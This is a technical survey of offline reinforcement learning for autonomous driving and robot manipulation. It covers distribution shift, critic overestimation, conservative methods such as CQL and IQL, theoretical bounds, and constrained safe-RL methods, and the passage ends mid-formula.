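# Offline reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and robot arms: safety constraints and real-time limits

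## What offline reinforcement learning is, and what cars and robot arms demand of it

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed log of past behaviour. The log records situations, the actions taken in them, and what followed. An algorithm uses this log to learn a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a machine senses into an action. The algorithm tries nothing out while it learns, which makes the method attractive for cars and robot arms, because a half-trained controller can injure people and break machinery. The difficulty is that the finished policy must then act in traffic or beside people, in situations that the log may not contain.

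### Decision processes, policies and Q-values

Reinforcement learning treats control as a Markov decision process. As Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the process consists of a set of states *s*, a set of actions *a*, transition probabilities *T(s′|s, a)* that describe where each action leads, a starting distribution, a reward *r(s, a)* and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(*a*|*s*) assigns a probability to each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

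$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here τ is a trajectory of states and actions, *H* is its length in steps, and the average is over the trajectories that π itself would produce. Much of the trouble with offline learning arises because π did not produce the trajectories in the log.

The Q-value *Q(s, a)* is the same discounted sum of future rewards, expected after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. The network that estimates Q-values is called the critic. A car never has access to the full state, because its cameras do not show what is behind a parked lorry. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore models driving as a partially observed process, in which the policy receives only observations.

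*Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025), from Toyota, uses camera images, speed and steering angle as the state. Each action is one of 4,096 candidate trajectories, obtained by clustering the paths of human drivers. A collision carries a penalty of 10 points and ends the episode, straying from the human driver's path carries a small penalty at every step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a van blocks the lane and that carrying on means hitting it three steps later. The Q-value of carrying on is 0.9³ × (−10), or about −7.3. If braking carries a penalty of 0.2 points on this step and each of the next three, and nothing afterwards, its Q-value is about −0.7, so a policy that picks the action with the higher Q-value brakes. If the van were thirty steps away, discounting would shrink the collision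 penalty to about 0.4 points and carrying on would have the higher Q-value, which is harmless as long as the car can still brake later.

### Three ways to learn a policy

Imitation learning needs only examples of good actions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write it as an ordinary supervised problem: given *N* observations *o* with expert targets *y*, find the network weights θ that minimise the average loss

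$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form, does only this, and its loss includes no reward. Yang and colleagues observe that two trajectories equally far from the demonstration can get the same loss, even if one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

Online reinforcement learning needs a reward and live trial and error. The policy acts, the algorithm updates it using the results, and the updated policy acts again. This process can find actions that no demonstrator chose. It also corrects a policy that overrates an action, but only after the policy takes that action and gets a poor result.

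Offline reinforcement learning needs a log that includes rewards. The person or system that chose the logged actions is called the behaviour policy, and it need not have been good. Noguchi and Yamamoto deliberately added noise to imitation-trained drivers in a simulator so that their log would contain collisions and wrong turns as well as successful drives. Their data could come from a simulator because "offline" describes only the training, not the source of the data. The algorithm then has to estimate what would have happened if the driver had done something else, which Levine and colleagues call a counterfactual query. Imitation learning doesn't have to do this, so it is easier to train, but its performance is tied to the quality of its demonstrators.

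Levine and colleagues call online data collection dangerous in autonomous driving and expensive in robotics. Exploration means taking actions whose results nobody knows yet, and on a public road this endangers people who have not agreed to take part. With a robot arm in a laboratory, trial and error is often feasible, but it takes time, wears the hardware and requires somebody to put the objects back. QT-Opt, a grasping system that their tutorial describes, learned from about 500,000 logged grasp attempts. At an assumed ten seconds per attempt, one arm would need about 58 days of continuous operation to collect them. A kitchen robot would also have to practise in many different kitchens, so there is good reason to reuse every attempt that any robot has already made.

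### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is the difference between the situations and actions in the log and those the new policy produces. It takes two forms, which occur at different times.

The shift in actions causes errors during training. To estimate a Q-value, the critic also has to estimate the value of the action the new policy would take next, and the log may contain no example of that action. Such an action is outside the log's support, the set of situations and actions with enough examples to learn from. The critic may greatly overestimate its value, and offline training collects no new data that could correct the error.

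The shift in states has no effect until the policy starts to act because, as Levine and colleagues note, the standard algorithms train the critic and the policy only on states from the log. Once the policy is driving, a small error puts the car slightly off the line that human drivers took, so the next camera image is a little unfamiliar and the next action a little worse. Dean Pomerleau had this problem as early as 1988 with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van. Human drivers seldom strayed from the path, so the network had no examples of how to get back to it.

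Suppose that a cloned policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the log. At each of *H* steps it may enter a state unlike those, and it may then keep erring until the end. The best available bound on the expected number of mistakes is *C* + *H*²ε, where *C* is a constant. If an expert instead labels the states that the policy itself reaches, the bound falls to *C* + *H*ε. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound allows 40 mistakes and the second 0.2, leaving the constant aside. The procedure behind the second bound is DAgger, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) tests on steering a car in a racing game. DAgger requires the unfinished policy to drive, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

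These bounds treat each action as either right or wrong. Steering angles and joint positions are continuous, and the theoretical results for continuous actions are worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some control problems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from expert data alone makes execution errors that grow exponentially with task length, relative to its errors on the training data, even though the system damps out disturbances by itself. The proof depends on the form of the policy and not on the learning algorithm, so it covers offline reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning.

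The theorem has limited scope because it concerns problems constructed to prove it, and there are ways to avoid its negative result. A policy can commit to an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that it computes once and carries out in order. It can also draw its actions from a richer random distribution, as diffusion policies do. Alternatively, the demonstrations can be spread widely enough to cover the area around the expert's path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites the negative result as its reason for studying chunks and exploratory demonstrations.

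Measurements on driving models support the general picture, with a qualification. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) compares time to collision, the seconds left before impact if nobody changes course, in the training data of SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, and in the model's own driving. The values were substantially lower when the model drove itself. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, measured the shift at junctions, in simulators reconstructed from real driving records. When they placed a model called garage at positions that a human driver had reached, its plan left a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames inside the junction. The figure was 12% when the model drove on from its own positions.

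However, errors do not accumulate evenly along a route. On straight road, a car that drifts usually steers itself back. On one of the simulators, four of the seven models tested completed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns. At a junction, even a small error in heading can cause failure. Gao and colleagues took turns that a model normally passed and rotated the car by 4° at the entry. Depending on the model, this made it fail between a fifth and a third of them, but only when the car was rotated to one particular side. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. The effect of errors therefore depends both on the length of the drive, which the bounds count, and on whether the policy has learned to recover at the place where the error occurs.

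### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the policy a logged situation and compares its output with the log. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect what happens next, so only this test can reveal the shift in states. The open-loop test needs far fewer resources, is almost perfectly repeatable, and is still widely used.

How well an open-loop test predicts closed-loop driving depends on the score used. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners that had taken both kinds of test. Distance from the human trajectory was a poor predictor. Across seven planners, its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was −0.36, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the planner with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM, a benchmark that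 checks a single four-second plan for collisions, road departures and progress, predicted closed-loop driving much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. The two rankings still differed in places. SafeDrive, the most cautious of the eight, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly is penalized.

Eight planners is a small sample, and a metric can rank planners well without predicting how well each one will drive. Gao and colleagues found that the plans of four leading models succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns in open loop, under a strict rule. In closed loop, the same four passed only 9–68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule was more lenient.

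*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons for such gaps. Open-loop scores often penalise a sound manoeuvre because it differs from the recorded one, and they usually leave out the reactions of other road users. Closed-loop tests also vary in how other road users react. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the car's driving affects what it sees next, but the surrounding traffic replays recorded paths and will not brake for it.

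### The control loop, and two meanings of "real time"

In a car, the control loop starts with cameras and other sensors. The policy typically computes a trajectory for the next few seconds, and a separate controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car moves, and the sensors take new readings. Each stage can add error. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) points out that the commands can become unstable if successive trajectories disagree. In an arm, cameras and joint sensors feed a policy that outputs target positions for the joints or the gripper, and motor controllers move the arm toward those targets. As a rough guide, a learned policy on either machine issues new outputs a few times to a few dozen times a second, while the controllers beneath it run at a hundred to a thousand cycles a second.

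The machines differ more in the consequences of failure. An arm that drops a cup can pick it up and try again, and the failed attempt becomes useful data, but a car that crashes can't retry. Lesser failures on the road can also cut a drive short. In one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, the released models never reached 16–40% of the turns, mostly because the benchmark had already ended the drive for leaving the route. An arm can usually freeze when something goes wrong, whereas a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger, and the same benchmark counts stalling as a failure. An arm striking a person is as irreversible as a car crash, though, and a car that drifts slightly on an empty road does no harm.

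"Real time" has two meanings here. The first is computing an action soon enough. Latency is the delay between sensing a situation and carrying out an action computed from it, and the situation keeps changing during that delay. In the junction experiments, holding a wrong plan for half a second left the car turned by 3–6°, about the size of error that made models fail. The second meaning is changing behaviour when conditions change, as when rain makes the road slippery or an arm picks up a heavier tool. A policy may have either property without the other. For example, a frozen network can compute an action within milliseconds but still drive on a wet road as if it were dry.

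### Four views and four questions

There are four views on how to make such policies safe. The most conservative is to learn from logs while keeping the policy close to actions that the logs support. The second is to train in simulation, where crashes do no harm. The third is to start from a log and let the robot keep learning from data it collects at work. The fourth is to rely on a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it breaks a safety rule.

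They disagree about how much real cars and arms have achieved so far with policies trained only on logged data, and about whether a policy can adapt to new conditions without retraining. They also disagree about whether large networks, and the checks placed around them, can produce an action in time. The hardest question is whether anyone can show that a policy is safe before it operates around the public.

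## The case for learning from logs alone

Image classifiers and speech recognisers became good largely because engineers could train big networks on big stores of recorded examples, and Levine and colleagues want the same for control. Online reinforcement learning fits that pattern badly because every new policy has to collect fresh experience. Learning from logs avoids the dangers of trial and error, and a log can grow to any size and serve tasks that nobody had in mind when it was recorded. In their example, a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers may be able to learn to make an onion and carrot soup without new practice. They also argue that the popularity of simulators supports their case, because few people would build detailed simulators by hand if training from logs worked reliably.

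Imitation learning shares most of these advantages, but it has no way to do better than the people whose behavior was logged. Suppose that in one record an arm grasps a cup cleanly, carries it to the shelf and then drops it. In another, it fumbles the grasp but sets the cup down properly on the shelf. Neither record is worth copying whole. But both pass through nearly the same state, with the cup held in front of the shelf, and a critic can learn that setting it down from there earns a reward. That value then counts towards the clean grasp in the first record, so the resulting policy grasps the cup cleanly and sets it down properly, a combination that appears in neither record. Researchers call this stitching. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that even failed attempts at navigation may contain stretches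 of a successful route.

### How the critic goes wrong

Stitching depends on passing values backwards from one step to the one before, and this is also where offline learning breaks down. For each logged transition, in which action *a* in state *s* earned reward *r* and led to state *s′*, Q-learning adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

$$\Big(Q(s,a)-\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\big]\Big)^2$$

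The term in square brackets is the Bellman target. The reward comes from the log, but the rest is the critic's estimate of the value of the best next action. The maximum runs over every possible *a′*, including actions that nobody took in *s′*. Methods with a separate policy network use that network's action instead of the maximum. This hardly helps, since they train the network to choose the action with the highest estimated value.

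In the van example from the previous section, with the same penalties and γ = 0.9, the log contains braking, worth about −0.7, and keeping to the lane, worth about −7.3, at the point where the car has to react. It contains no swerve into the oncoming lane at that point. The true value of a swerve there is −10, because it would cause an immediate collision with an approaching lorry. The critic's only examples of swerving come from empty roads, where the penalty is close to zero, so its estimate for this swerve is −0.1, and the maximum selects it over braking.

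One step earlier, the driver could brake gently or keep to the lane, and the log includes both actions. Braking gently is worth −0.4. Keeping to the lane has no immediate penalty and leads to the state just described, so its correct target is 0.9 × (−0.7), or −0.63, and gentle braking is the better choice. If the calculation uses the overrated value of the swerve, which is missing from the log, the target becomes 0.9 × (−0.1), or −0.09, and keeping to the lane wrongly looks better.

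If the critic's estimate for the swerve had been −15, the mistake would have done no harm, because the maximum would have excluded it. Errors on unlogged actions therefore don't cancel out, since taking the maximum drops underestimates and keeps overestimates. The resulting bias grows with the number of actions to choose from. If all 4,096 trajectories available to Noguchi and Yamamoto's policy were equally good, and the critic's errors were independent with a standard deviation of one point, the highest estimate would on average be about 3.6 points too high.

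Each step backwards multiplies an old error by γ. At γ = 0.9 the error halves in about seven steps, but at 0.99, a more common setting for long tasks, it takes about 69. New errors also add up. If every target is too high by δ, the total error approaches δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ at γ = 0.9 and 100δ at γ = 0.99.

Further training on the same log doesn't remove the problem. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a standard actor-critic algorithm learned to make a simulated two-legged robot run, using only logged data. The policy's actual performance first rose and then fell sharply as training went on. A larger log did not generally prevent this decline, which otherwise resembles overfitting.

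### Remedies and their costs

One family of remedies keeps the policy near the behaviour policy π_β:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dist}(\pi,\pi_\beta)\le\varepsilon$$

Here 𝒟 is the log and "dist" is some measure of how far apart the two policies are. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) enforces the limit through the choice of candidates. It trains a generative model on the logged actions, draws a handful of actions from that model, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest Q-value:

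$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_N\}}Q(s,a),\qquad a_i\sim\hat\pi_\beta(\cdot\,|\,s)$$

TD3+BC is simpler. It adds a behaviour cloning term to an ordinary actor-critic method, and Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, write an objective of this form as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,\mu_\pi(s))+\alpha\log\pi(a\,|\,s)\big]$$

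where μ_π(s) is the policy's average action. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width, the second term is, apart from a constant, a penalty on the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one. The weight α sets how strongly the policy has to resemble the log.

A policy kept close to the logged driving may also inherit the drivers' faults. A common way to keep it close is to give each action a probability proportional to π_β(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/α). The swerve then has probability zero however much the critic overestimates its value, because no driver in the log swerved. But suppose the drivers were inattentive and braked for the van only 10% of the time. With α = 1, the new policy brakes 99% of the time. With α = 5, a stronger constraint, it brakes only 29% of the time, even though the critic's estimates for both logged actions are correct. A constraint on support alone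 would avoid this, because it forbids only actions absent from the log and lets the policy choose a rare one every time. Levine and colleagues prefer it for that reason, but with continuous actions nobody can determine the support exactly. Many of these methods also need a model of the behaviour policy, which can be wrong. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a single bell curve fitted to their steering peaks in the middle, where the obstacle is.

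Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy alone and lowers the critic's estimates. To the usual squared error it adds the penalty

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

The action with the highest value dominates the first part, and training pushes that value down. The second part pushes the values of logged actions back up. In the van example, if the logged driver braked, about 65% of the downward push falls on swerving and 35% on braking, while braking gets all of the upward push. The value of swerving therefore falls and the value of braking rises until the squared error, which ties logged actions to their targets, stops the change. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) applies the same penalty to logs of human driving.

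With a suitable α and without the second part of its penalty, CQL's estimate provably lies below the true value of every action. Levine and colleagues report that this estimate is far too pessimistic. The full penalty works better in practice, but it guarantees a lower bound only on average over the actions the policy takes. If the log is small, the critic can still undervalue actions that appear in it only a few times. This matters for cars because emergency manoeuvres are rare in any log of normal driving.

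Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks the critic about an unlogged action at all. It trains a second network, *V(s)*, to estimate the value of the better logged actions in each state, and uses *V(s′)* in the Bellman target where Q-learning has the maximum. The loss for this network is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(x<0)\big|\,x^2\Big],\qquad x=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

With τ = 0.5 it treats errors in both directions alike, and *V* is the average of the logged values. As τ approaches 1, underestimates count for much more than overestimates, and *V* rises towards the best logged value. If half the drivers braked for the van and half did not, *V* is −4.0 at τ = 0.5 and about −1.4 at τ = 0.9. The swerve does not affect *V* at any τ. If only one driver in ten braked, *V* is −4.0 even at τ = 0.9. A good action that is rare counts for less than it should, and a higher τ would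 help but would make *V* rely on very few examples.

These remedies all concern unfamiliar actions. According to *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026), they offer little help once the machine has entered an unfamiliar state. The paper's method adds noise to logged states during training and rewards actions that should lead back to states common in the log. On 15 datasets of simulated locomotion, it averaged 89.0 points, against 67.4 for CQL. Steering back to familiar states may not explain the gain, because two earlier methods with the same aim averaged 70.2 and 76.3, below the 82.9 of EDAC, which only makes the critic more cautious about uncertain actions.

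### What theory guarantees

Any guarantee needs an assumption about what the log covers. Kumar and colleagues use a coefficient *C\**, the smallest number that satisfies

$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^*\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

where *d\** is the share of time that the best possible policy spends on each pair of state and action, and μ is the share of the log that the pair takes up. If the log came from the best policy, *C\** is 1. If some action that the best policy needs is twenty times rarer in the log than in that policy's own behaviour, *C\** is at least 20. The log can leave out any number of bad actions. But if it lacks even one action that the best policy would take, no finite *C\** exists and there is no guarantee. For a car, that might be the right response to a child running out from between parked vans.

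Let *N* be the number of logged transitions, |*S*| the number of states and *H* = 1/(1 − γ) the effective length of the task, and suppose that the total reward of an attempt is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\text{cloning: }\ \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}\qquad\quad \text{pessimistic RL: }\ \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

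The second bound is for a reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts a penalty from each reward. The penalty shrinks as the log contains more examples of that state and action. With 1,000 states, a horizon of 100, ten million transitions and a perfect log, the bound is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for reinforcement learning. At *C\** = 1.01, the bound for cloning rises to 0.51, while the bound for reinforcement learning stays at 0.11. More data would lower the bound for reinforcement learning further, but would not bring the bound for cloning below 0.5, because even an exact copy of the drivers would repeat their mistakes. These are upper bounds on the loss, and either method may do much better on a given task.

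Kumar and colleagues prove that when *C\** = 1, every offline method loses about |*S*|*H*/*N* on some problem, so cloning is close to the best possible in that case. Levine and colleagues cite a proof that every offline method's worst-case loss grows with *H*² if rewards can add up at every step and the total is not capped at 1.

An engineer would probably struggle to use such results to certify a particular car. They rely on counts of visits to states from a finite list, but a car's cameras almost never record the same image twice. *C\** also depends on how the best policy would behave, which the engineer is trying to find out. In 2020 Levine and colleagues knew of no useful condition one could check in a log to be sure that learning from it would succeed.

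### When it should beat imitation

Reinforcement learning therefore has no general advantage when the demonstrations are perfect. Kumar and colleagues argue that perfect demonstrations are uncommon, and that *C\** can exceed 1 even with a flawless expert, because the machine may start its task from different places than the expert did.

Their analysis also favours reinforcement learning where only a few states are critical. They call a state non-critical if many actions there are nearly as good as the best one, with a Q-value at most ε/*H* lower. A robot arm that is still far from an object can approach it in many ways, but has little freedom when it grasps. Reinforcement learning can use rewards to learn that most approaches are fine, whereas cloning uses its data to reproduce the expert's exact choice. If no more than about one state in *H* is critical, and the log covers every state and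 action well enough, a policy-constraint method does at least as well as cloning. Walking along a cliff edge doesn't meet the first condition, because every step is critical. Driving may partly meet it, judging by the harmless drift on straight roads and the failures at junctions that Gao and colleagues measured.

Noisy data can be better than expert data. If an expert sometimes strays and then recovers, the log includes examples of recovery. Under a further coverage condition, the bound for reinforcement learning then grows with √*H* instead of *H*. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three simulated manipulation tasks with scripted demonstrators. Cloning the expert succeeded in 15–33% of attempts. CQL trained on the same expert data succeeded in 12–23% before tuning and 24–52% after careful tuning. When trained on an equal amount of data that included failed attempts by a noisier script,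 CQL succeeded in 86–92%.

The tuning used only the log. This is essential, because an engineer who picks the best policy by trying dozens on the real machine is no longer learning offline. The advantage was much less clear with human demonstrations. On a simulated robot hand, tuned CQL scored 78% at hammering and cloning scored 71%, but at opening a door CQL scored 79% and cloning 86%. The margins of error overlap in both tasks. The theory therefore best supports offline reinforcement learning when the logs contain varied mistakes, and supports it less well when they record competent people doing their jobs, as most car makers' logs do.

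### Is the critic really the bottleneck?

All the remedies above try to prevent harm from the critic's errors. Park and colleagues doubt that these errors are the main obstacle to offline learning. They trained critics and policies separately in eight simulated environments, varied the amount of data each received, and compared 15,488 runs. In most environments, the method of turning Q-values into a policy mattered more than the method of learning them.

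IQL usually obtains its policy by weighted cloning, which copies every logged action with a weight of exp(α(*Q* − *V*)). In 15 of 16 settings, the TD3+BC type of objective did as well or better. On a simulated walking task with IQL critics, it scored 191, compared with 99 for weighted cloning. Weighted cloning wastes data, because a transition with weight *e*¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight *e*². Its weights are also always positive, so it never directly trains the policy to avoid a bad action. The TD3+BC type of objective lets the policy favour actions with higher Q-values, even if they are somewhat outside the logged ones. This gain comes from relaxing the caution that the remedies were meant to provide, and a benchmark score doesn't measure the resulting risk on a road.

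Park and colleagues then let policies trained offline practice live on six tasks, and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many of the tasks, the policies did not improve on states like those in the log, only on the states they reached themselves. The error on those states was the best predictor of performance. This suggests that the remedies already work where the log has data, and that the remaining problem is that policies reach states unlike those in the log. Park and colleagues therefore recommend logs with wide coverage, even if the data is of lower quality.

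The comparison of methods had one exception, a large maze with sparse rewards and long, imperfect records, where the way of learning the Q-values mattered more. Later work has made this exception look important. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) attributes poor performance on complex long tasks to their length, since larger networks didn't fix it and nine sets of changes to the networks and training settings made no substantial difference. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the number of steps across which the critic has to pass values back. At ten decisions a second, an event ten seconds away is 100 steps away, and a one-step target adds error at each step. Targets that span ten logged steps reduce this to ten updates, but they include any mistakes the driver made on the way. The paper's proposed method shortens the chain without taking on these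 mistakes, and it outperformed both kinds of target on two sets of benchmarks. So the critic is probably a minor problem on short tasks and a serious one on long tasks.

### Safe behaviour under a wrong reward

Pessimism can also help keep a robot safe when the logged rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward, using logs in which they had replaced the true rewards with zeros, random values or the negatives of the true rewards. The resulting policies often outperformed both the behaviour policy and a clone of it at hopping, and kept the robot upright for longer. Occasionally they beat policies trained on the correct rewards. The effect appeared with five algorithms, including CQL and IQL, and on dozens of datasets.

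The explanation has two parts. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm assigns very low values to anything that leads out of the log's support, so in effect it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c}\le 0,\qquad c(s,a)=\mathbb{1}\big[\mu(s,a)=0\big]$$

where *r̃* is the reward in the log, right or wrong, and *c* charges one point for every step outside the support. Nobody has to write this constraint down, as it follows from the pessimism. It also looks ahead, which cloning does not. An action may be common in the log and still lead, a few steps later, to a place where the records stop.

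The other part is how people collect data. The hopping robot's records end when it falls, so only records of upright hopping are long, and a policy must keep the robot upright to stay within them. Li and colleagues show the same effect in a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Records that touch the lava end early, while records that reach the key can continue there indefinitely. The pessimistic algorithm gives the lowest value to records that end early, so it finds the key with any of the three false rewards, while the clone fails. They call such data positively biased, meaning that every policy that stays within the support and does well on the false reward also does well on the true one. They prove that, given this bias, the coverage assumption described earlier and enough pessimism, the learned policy is close to the best one and seldom leaves the support.

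If an algorithm scores well on a benchmark even with all rewards set to zero, part of its score comes from the data. Li and colleagues suggest routinely training on false rewards to check for this. Several of the comparisons above between reinforcement learning and imitation use datasets from the same benchmark collection but don't include such a check.

It also conflicts with the advice to collect wide coverage. Bad driving in a log can help a policy learn to recover, but it also puts bad driving inside the data's support, where pessimism no longer keeps the policy away from it. Training on Noguchi and Yamamoto's log, which includes deliberate collisions, therefore depends on a correct penalty for collisions. Training on a log of careful drivers depends on it less, but the policy learns little about getting out of trouble. Ordinary traffic data isn't reliably biased towards safe driving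 either. Most people who follow the car in front too closely arrive safely, so their records are as long as anyone else's. Li and colleagues warn that where the bias runs against what the user wants, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. A developer who can't be sure that every habit in the log is safe has reason to state the limits as separate cost constraints.

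## Writing safety limits into offline training

With a single reward score, the developer must decide how much progress justifies a given amount of danger. Noguchi and Yamamoto subtract 10 points for a collision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pulling into a tight gap in traffic saves 0.3 points of delay and causes a collision one time in fifty. The expected penalty is 0.2 points, so a policy that maximises reward takes the gap every time. A penalty of 20 points would prevent this, but the policy would still take a gap that saved 0.5 points at the same risk.

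A constrained Markov decision process keeps danger out of the reward. It adds two things to an ordinary decision process: a cost *c(s, a)*, which is never negative, and a budget κ for the expected total cost. Offline methods then solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\kappa,\quad \mathrm{dist}(\pi,\pi_\beta)\le\varepsilon$$

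The last condition is the policy constraint from the previous section. For a car, the cost might be 1 for each collision and for each step off the road. For an arm, it might be 1 whenever the contact force exceeds a limit. A budget of 0.01 collisions per attempt rules out the gap, however much time it saves, because its expected cost is 0.02.

### Finding the price of danger from a log

The usual way to solve this problem turns the budget back into a price, but leaves the algorithm to find the price:

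$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ V_r^{\pi}-\lambda\,\big(V_c^{\pi}-\kappa\big)$$

Here *V_r* and *V_c* are the expected totals of reward and cost, and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the number of reward points charged for each unit of cost. The algorithm improves the policy at the current price, estimates the policy's total cost *Ĉ*, and then changes the price by a small step ν:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\nu(\hat C-\kappa)\}$$

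The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

An online algorithm can run the policy and count its violations, but an offline algorithm has to estimate that count, *Ĉ*, from records of other people's behaviour. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure as highly unstable. Suppose the limit is 5 violations and the policy commits 8, but the estimate is 4. The update then lowers the penalty for violations when it should raise it, and the next policy is less careful. The estimate tends to be too low because a policy trained to avoid estimated violations prefers actions whose violations the critic has underestimated, just as a policy trained on Q-values prefers actions whose value the critic has overestimated. The paper reports that methods of this type often oscillate or end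 up so cautious that they earn almost no reward.

O3SRL simplifies the search for λ, the penalty weight on safety cost. It allows only a few values, five in the main tests, and treats the choice among them as a multi-armed bandit problem. After every ten training steps, it draws the next value at random, with lower odds for values under which the policy has achieved a high combined score for reward and safety. When the policy exceeds its safety cost limit, a large λ gives it a low score, so large values are drawn more often. Each round needs only a rough estimate of the combined score, with no separate evaluation of the policy's safety cost.

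The paper proves that this procedure approaches the best solution as the log, the number of rounds and the number of penalty weights grow. The proof covers an average over the policies from all rounds, each nearly optimal for its penalty weight. The version that Chemingui and colleagues tested trains each policy only briefly and keeps the last one, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

### What an average hides

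Even a perfect estimate of expected cost doesn't show how the cost is spread across drives. Suppose a cost of 1 is a brief excursion over a lane marking and a cost of 100 is a serious crash. Over 1,000 drives, one policy has a cost of 1 on every drive, while another has a cost of 100 on ten drives and no cost on the rest. Both average 1 per drive, so both meet a budget of 1, but few people would regard them as equally safe.

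A lower budget only partly solves this. At a budget of 0.1, the second policy could still have one serious crash in 1,000 drives. The budget would also exclude a policy whose only fault is crossing a lane marking on every fifth drive. The developer can count crashes more heavily toward the budget, but that again means choosing weights, this time for different kinds of danger.

### Penalised actions and budgets as inputs

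Constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ), from 2022, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. It trains a generative model on the logged actions to recognise actions unlike them. It raises the estimated cost of those unfamiliar actions, and trains the reward critic only on transitions whose estimated cost is acceptable. In the van example from the previous section, the unlogged swerve would get a high cost, so its overrated value would no longer spread to earlier steps.

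CPQ's penalty can make nearly everything look unsafe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested CPQ on nine simulated driving tasks. CPQ stayed within the cost limit on all nine, but its average reward was below that of the worst drive in the log. But the penalty didn't reliably produce caution, since CPQ's average cost on nine other simulated tasks, mostly navigation and running, was more than eleven times the limit.

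The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a sequence model that uses no critic. It is trained by imitation to predict the next action from recent states and actions, together with the reward and cost still to come in the same logged record. At deployment, the user enters a desired reward and a cost limit, and the model produces the actions that usually followed such values in the log. One trained model can therefore work with different cost limits.

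Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) treats the target reward and the cost budget alike, although only the budget is a limit. A user may ask for a combination of reward and cost that no record contains. The log may also hold few records whose total cost is close to the budget, so the model has few examples to imitate where a small error would break the limit.

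Their remedy, boundary-to-region supervision, first discards every record that exceeds the budget. It then shifts the remaining costs-to-go so that every record starts from the full budget:

$$\hat C'_t=\hat C_t+\big(\kappa-C(\tau)\big)$$

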